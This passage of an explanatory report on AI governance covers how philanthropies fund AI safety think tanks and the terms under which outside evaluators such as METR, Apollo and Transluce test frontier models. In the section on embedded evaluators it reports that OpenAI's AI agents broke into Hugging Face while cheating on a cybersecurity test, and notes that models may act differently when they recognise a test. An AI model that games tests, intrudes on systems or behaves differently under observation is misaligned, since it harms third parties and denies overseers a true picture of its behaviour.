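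Calls for proposals probably matter more to university researchers than to think tanks. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. It made 226 public grants for AI safety in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million.

### Topics chosen with a funder in mind

Directors usually leave no record of the ideas they drop because nobody would fund them. But grant terms can show how much reason a director has to worry about the donor's opinion.

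The figures below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

| Recipient | Date | Amount (millions) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 | To start the center, over five years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8.0 | General support |
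| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 | General support, over three years |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 | At the president's discretion |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 | At the president's discretion |
| RAND | 2024, two gifts | $7.5 | At the president's discretion |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6.0 | At the president's discretion |
| RAND | 2025 | $2.5 | At the president's discretion |
| IAPS | Undated, probably January 2024 | $2.9 | Salaries and operating costs |
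| IAPS | April 2024 | $0.8 | Salaries and operating costs |

GovAI gives no amounts but says that most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy.

None of this money was given for a specific report. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, divided the October 2023 gift among a policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy also reports that he gave the $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which later became part of CAST.

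Discretion over how to spend donations gives an institution less freedom when the money comes in small installments. RAND received six gifts in about three years, averaging $5.3 million, and a president who spent one on research the donor thought pointless might not get another. CSET's first grant lasted five years, so its researchers had much more time to publish something unwelcome before renewal was discussed.

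Funders can also state a preference when they give general support. When Open Philanthropy gave CSET $38.9 million for general support, it said the money was particularly for work on security and AI. CSET could have spent more of it on biotechnology, but its managers knew the funder's preference.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped found, accepts its main corporate funding only as general support. It does this to keep companies from having undue influence on its agenda, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Under this rule, a company can't commission a particular report, but it can still stop giving.

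CSET offers a partial test of whether an organization picks topics to please its donor. CSET's *Funding Policy*, which lists donors over the center's whole history, places only Open Philanthropy in the top category, $10 million or more. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among the donors for 2025. The largest donors that year were Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Several foundations gave smaller sums, including Hewlett, which had given $275,000 for 12 months in October 2024, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

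CSET's subjects mostly stayed the same after Open Philanthropy's gifts stopped, which suggests that it had not chosen them to suit the funder. In 2025 its teams still worked on China's military, cybersecurity, biotechnology, the workforce and semiconductor supply chains. The biggest addition is the frontier AI team, whose subjects are closer to Coefficient Giving's concerns than much of the older work is.

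CSET probably noticed that frontier AI had become much more important, though it may instead hope to win the funder back. The test is also weak because CSET may still have been spending its earlier grants in 2025.

### Backing people who already agree

Open Philanthropy explained in unusual detail why it created CSET. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes Matheny, the center's founding director, as broadly sharing Open Philanthropy's interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. Matheny had directed the US intelligence community's research agency, spent years in global health, and co-founded a nonprofit called New Harvest. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left.

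Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $38.9 million that August, so its support did not depend on him alone.

Open Philanthropy also funded RAND after Matheny became its president, making the first of its gifts there in April 2023. It cited his record at the intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before she helped start the center.

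The funder had a large effect on the field, even though these researchers took the risks of AI seriously without being told to. Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers are divided equally among five subjects, and a donor who cares about one of them pays for 20 more people to study it. That subject's share of the field rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, although none of the original researchers has changed subject or lost funding.

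In 2019, Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government regulation of AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might prompt it by drawing officials' attention to AI. It funded CSET partly because it thought the center shared its caution.

### The dispute over RAND's donors

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had strongly influenced President Biden's October executive order on AI. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

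Some of the criticism came from RAND employees, who worried that the organization had become a way to put the movement's ideas into policy, according to DFD's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to do research on important topics and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson also said RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. The reply fairly answers the charge that RAND acted improperly by advising the White House, but it is less useful to an employee who wanted to know why RAND chose to study these risks.

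In a September 2024 letter, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security center, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Cruz also cited the $16 million in gifts and Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic. He asked RAND to explain its role and name the staff involved.

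The match between the testimony and the order is good evidence that RAND influenced the White House, or that both drew on the same ideas, but poor evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. Only the $5.5 million gift of April 2023 came before the testimony. The larger gift is dated October, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose. RAND may have expected more money when Alstott testified, but Cruz's letter doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for any of the six recommendations.

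Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook. However, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

The Examiner used newly released documents to report on an earlier case, in which Matheny, then working in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work there. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already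 agree with them.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. But RAND's October 2026 donor list still includes unrestricted funding that Coefficient Giving recommended.

Worries about who pays for AI safety research also extended to government money. In the same week as Politico's report, House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about how its new AI Safety Institute would fund research, and stressed the need for diligence. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, describes the letter.

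### Who funds AI safety, and the new money in 2026

A digest of AI safety funders, compiled in 2026 mostly from public information, estimates that they gave about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $400 million of that, or 72 percent. These figures are rough because the digest counts some money twice, as when one funder gives through another, and leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving didn't publish.

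The figures also cover all AI safety work, not just technical governance, and nobody seems to have published a separate total for governance. They leave out government contracts. MITRE's national security center alone spent $1.5 billion in fiscal 2025, almost three times the digest's total, although only an unknown part of that concerned AI.

Philanthropic funding was set to grow quickly in 2026.

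| Funder | Given in 2025 (millions) | Expected in 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 | $1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 | $100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | $30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 | $20 |

Some of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. Longview's, for example, is double what it had reported by June. If the figures are about right, total funding will more than triple to nearly $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56 percent. Researchers it turns down will then have more places to apply, which should make it easier to study questions that Coefficient Giving considers unimportant, unless the new funders have similar priorities.

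The OpenAI Foundation is the most important newcomer because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its program on what it calls AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the program.

A researcher funded by the foundation might find that an OpenAI model is dangerous, or propose a rule that would delay its release. Either could reduce the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. The foundation could protect itself without interfering in any study, by favoring subjects that pose no threat to the company. For example, it could favor research on defending hospitals against cyberattacks, which is valuable and unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, over research on how a regulator could inspect OpenAI's unreleased models, which might cost the company a great deal. However, the foundation does include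 model safety among its subjects, and as a charity that has promised to give money away, it has less reason than other shareholders to maximize its wealth.

Think tanks' rules for protecting their independence were not written for nonprofit donors with financial ties to AI companies. GovAI says it does not currently accept donations from for-profit organizations, and IAPS takes money only from nonprofit funders and individuals. The OpenAI Foundation and Moskovitz's charity, which holds a stake in Anthropic, would pass both tests because they are nonprofits. GovAI and IAPS also refuse money that they believe could compromise their independence, and they would have to rely on this vaguer rule to turn down such donors.

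The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has a rule that is stricter in one respect because it accepts no primary funding from governments or corporations, according to CFG's *Our funding*. But this rule, too, restricts funders by type of organization rather than by what they own. A better rule would depend on whether the research affects the value of the funder's assets.

### What each kind of funder pays for

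| Who pays | Questions they tend to pay for | Examples | Questions they have less reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Whether a system is good enough for a stated use, and how to apply a rule that exists | MITRE's assurance work, the AI Office's project on weapons risks | Whether a rule they have just adopted is mistaken |
| Philanthropists | Dangers that have not yet occurred, and rules that no government has adopted | IAPS's work on chip smuggling, much of GovAI's research | Routine failures of systems already in use |
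| Companies and their foundations | Broad studies of AI risk and policy, and safety problems shared by the industry | The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's support for MIT's expert survey, Google.org's gifts to CSET | Rules that would restrict their own products |

Researchers sometimes argue against a donor's interests. Nvidia gave CSET between $1,000 and $14,999 in 2025, and CSET researchers still argued the next spring for limiting China's access to American chips. But the gift was small, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with a large one.

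Some questions, such as how inspectors could enforce a halt to AI development, appeal to few funders. Governments don't currently want a halt, and AI companies have obvious reasons not to pay for research on enforcing one. That leaves a few philanthropists, such as Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and lists "off-switches" among his priorities. MIRI, which works on off-switches, has also raised money from the public.

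Small engineering problems in enforcement may be hard to fund. For example, a tool that let chip foundries check customers' designs against the export threshold would make the rule easier to enforce. But a donor concerned with catastrophe may think it too minor, and a foundry has little reason to pay for something that could drive customers away.

Checking the field's own research seems to have the fewest sponsors. An example would be testing whether other experts arrive at risk estimates similar to GovAI's. No funder in the 2026 digest lists such checks as a priority, although its descriptions are short. The institutions with the most relevant knowledge are those that did the original work, and they have the least reason to look for mistakes in it.

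### Do funders follow researchers?

The opposite explanation is that researchers identify the important questions and funders then pay for the research. Matheny was interested in emerging technology and in doing good cost-effectively long before Open Philanthropy gave him $55 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended that grant, could reasonably say he had found someone with a good plan and helped him carry it out.

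The same event can also lead researchers and funders to the same topic independently. For example, a researcher and a donor who both read about the rapid progress RAND saw in its biological tests might each decide to focus on biological risks.

This explanation is convincing for individual researchers but much less so for institutions. CSET's analysts may well have wanted to study Chinese technology, but a 60-person center with its own data team could not have existed without several years of guaranteed funding. The number of full-time technical governance jobs also depends on what funders will pay for. Researchers probably supplied most of the ideas, and funders decided which ones got enough staff to become programs.

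A funder can do harm even when its grantees already share its priorities. If three think tanks reach the same conclusion, an official may take them for three independent opinions. GovAI, IAPS and CSET have all received large grants from the same philanthropy, which could have chosen them because they share a view of the future.

### Data that would separate influence from agreement

The most useful comparison would be between researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, because both groups would have had similar plans when they applied. Someone who didn't know which researchers had won could classify their publications by topic for the three years before and the three years after the decision.

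Suppose papers on catastrophic risk rose from 20 to 50 percent of grant winners' work, and from 20 to 40 percent of the work of researchers who did not win. The winners' share would probably have risen by 20 points without the grant, as the whole field changed, so the grant's effect would be about 10 points. If both shares rose equally, funders would mainly be choosing researchers rather than changing what they study.

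Researchers who don't get a grant may leave the field and stop publishing, so the study would also have to record who stayed. If grant recipients were much more likely to stay, but those who stayed in either group rarely changed topics, that would support the view that funders shape the field mostly by deciding who can work in it.

Coefficient Giving could supply the data for such a study if it kept notes on people it considered but did not fund. Manifund, the platform where SaferAI once sought money for engineers, already publishes its grants. Its 234 grants in 2025 averaged only about $26,000, which is probably too little to change anyone's career.

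Think tanks could state in each report who funded it, whether the money was restricted, and who proposed the topic. RAND and CSET publish lists of donors, but these lists don't show which donor funded which report. Think tanks could also publish a record of projects they abandoned for lack of money, since outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing which questions went unfunded.

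## Access to governments and AI companies, and independence from them

Some technical governance researchers depend on governments and AI companies for evidence as well as money. A researcher with a security clearance can read intelligence about China's chips, and an evaluator inside an AI company can test models the company has not released. In return, they accept limits on what they publish. People who have held a clearance usually have to let the government review later writing that might draw on classified information. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and the company often sees a draft before publication. It may also not invite back an evaluator who criticizes it. Federally funded research centers get access on similar terms through agreements with their sponsors.

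Researchers outside governments and AI companies can publish and campaign as they like, but they know less. CSET's analysts, for instance, could not tell from Chinese procurement records how many American chips the country's military was using. An intelligence analyst might know the number but could not publish it.

### The case for working inside

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the final version also can't tell whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

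Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners in its offices. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank must accept its examiners, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

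Evaluators with access can still criticize the companies that grant it. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its use of AI in research posed little risk. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and objected to the sample size and wording of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access.

### What evaluators can publish

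When METR got this access in October, it was already studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that study, it interviewed staff and analyzed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

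Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason to take the second point seriously, but the redactions also protected Anthropic's business as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

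Anthropic agreed to narrower redactions for a separate METR team, which has worked in Anthropic's offices since October. Anthropic's other evaluators and OpenAI's have different terms. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the extracts from Apollo's terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

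| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
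| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, at least one of them internal, with selected safety tests and transcripts | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |

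Transluce can study an internal model but can't publish results about it, although the public knows least about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Confidential tips are also almost impossible. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

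Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### The case for staying outside

Some of the best evidence for staying independent of AI companies comes from METR. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public knowing. It also set a fairly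 high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

An organization that never asks for access avoids this pressure. SaferAI didn't need permission to score companies' published safety policies, but it could judge only the text of those policies. METR could also examine what the companies did.

Critics also doubt that an investigation can be independent if the company being investigated chooses its terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of the research teams and choose which staff the teams meet. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published support much of the article's criticism.

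Limited access can also weaken research. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than people's.

Even unlimited access would not make the tests reliable. Anka Reuel, first author of the catalog of open problems in technical AI governance, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well. Testing many agents working together adds more sources of error.

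### Does access change the findings?

METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence that access gives researchers information the public lacks. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was as consistent with a factor of 1.3 as with 1.97.

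The private data also affected METR's view of the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A careful outsider might have come close to the same estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic had publicly put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before starting, and its surprise may mean it had paid too little attention to the companies' claims.

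A better test would give three teams the same question. An embedded team would work inside the company, a second team would use only public documents, and a third would see the embedded team's confidential evidence but have no continuing relationship with the company. Each team would record its estimates before comparing them with the others'. If the team with public documents disagreed with both of the others, the confidential evidence would be the likely reason. If only the embedded team reached a milder conclusion, its relationship with the company would be a more likely explanation. Any two teams can disagree, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison.

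As an easier first step, evaluators could publish their best estimates from public information before entering a company, then report how much those estimates changed.

### Lobbying and nonpartisan research

US law limits outsiders' freedom to campaign. RAND, MIRI, Transluce and most other American nonprofits in the field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They can't support or oppose candidates for office. They can lobby, but lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of their activities, which the law doesn't define precisely.

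Most charities can instead choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $6 million a year can therefore spend $450,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that can go toward urging the public to contact legislators. The limit reaches $1 million when a charity spends $17 million, so an organization as large as RAND could spend only about 0.2 percent of its budget on lobbying under this option.

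For these charities, lobbying means giving legislators a view on specific legislation or urging the public to do so. It doesn't include comments on an agency's draft rule, such as an export control, or technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. Nonpartisan research is also exempt, even if it favors or opposes a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinions, is available to more than one side and doesn't directly urge readers to act.

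CSET describes its analysis as nonpartisan, but its researchers argued in April 2026 for limiting China's access to American chips. MIRI openly wants governments to build an Off Switch. The tax rules treat technical papers from both organizations the same way, because the rules depend on what staff write and whom they urge to act. Federal regulations count a treaty as legislation once the president's representatives begin negotiating it, so MIRI can promote its draft treaty freely for now. If the US government began negotiating such a treaty, some of that promotion would count as lobbying.

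CSET and MIRI differ more in what their staff can do with their findings. A CSET researcher can explain to both parties what a chip bill would do, and both are likely to listen because the center hasn't campaigned for it, whereas a policy specialist at MIRI can ask a senator to vote for a bill. Someone who wants to advocate for bills as well as explain them would probably be happier at MIRI.

Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, and contractors can't charge lobbying costs to the federal government, so a charity that wants to lobby needs unrestricted money.

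### New work for evaluators and auditors

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

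By late November, Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had given METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told its critics that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

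OpenAI presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised outside evaluators before they signed it, so the best test of the accord will be whether the other four companies also bring in outside evaluators.

These arrangements have created little work so far. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI for four months, the equivalent of two people working for a year. Illinois will not require large developers to undergo annual independent audits until 2028. If ten developers each needed an annual audit the size of Apollo's pilot, the work would occupy about 20 people full-time. California's registry should make auditors easier to find, but only mandatory audits would create steady work.

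Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its proposed framework for what an audit should cover has four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Nonprofits may not get most of the paid work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for these assessments, so donors cover their salaries. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, part of it for risk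 assessments and investigations of AI incidents.

Transluce expects to develop a larger program of embedded evaluators. In its announcement, it invites readers to look at its open roles but names no job created for the program. METR's team was in Anthropic's offices about a month after Amodei's pledge, so most of the team probably already worked for METR. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named RAND, CSET, GovAI or IAPS as an evaluator.

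Applicants should ask what they will be allowed to publish and what jobs they can take afterward. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols, which may delay a move to certain jobs. Confidentiality could also make the next job harder to get, since many employers ask for a writing sample and an evaluator's best work may be heavily redacted.
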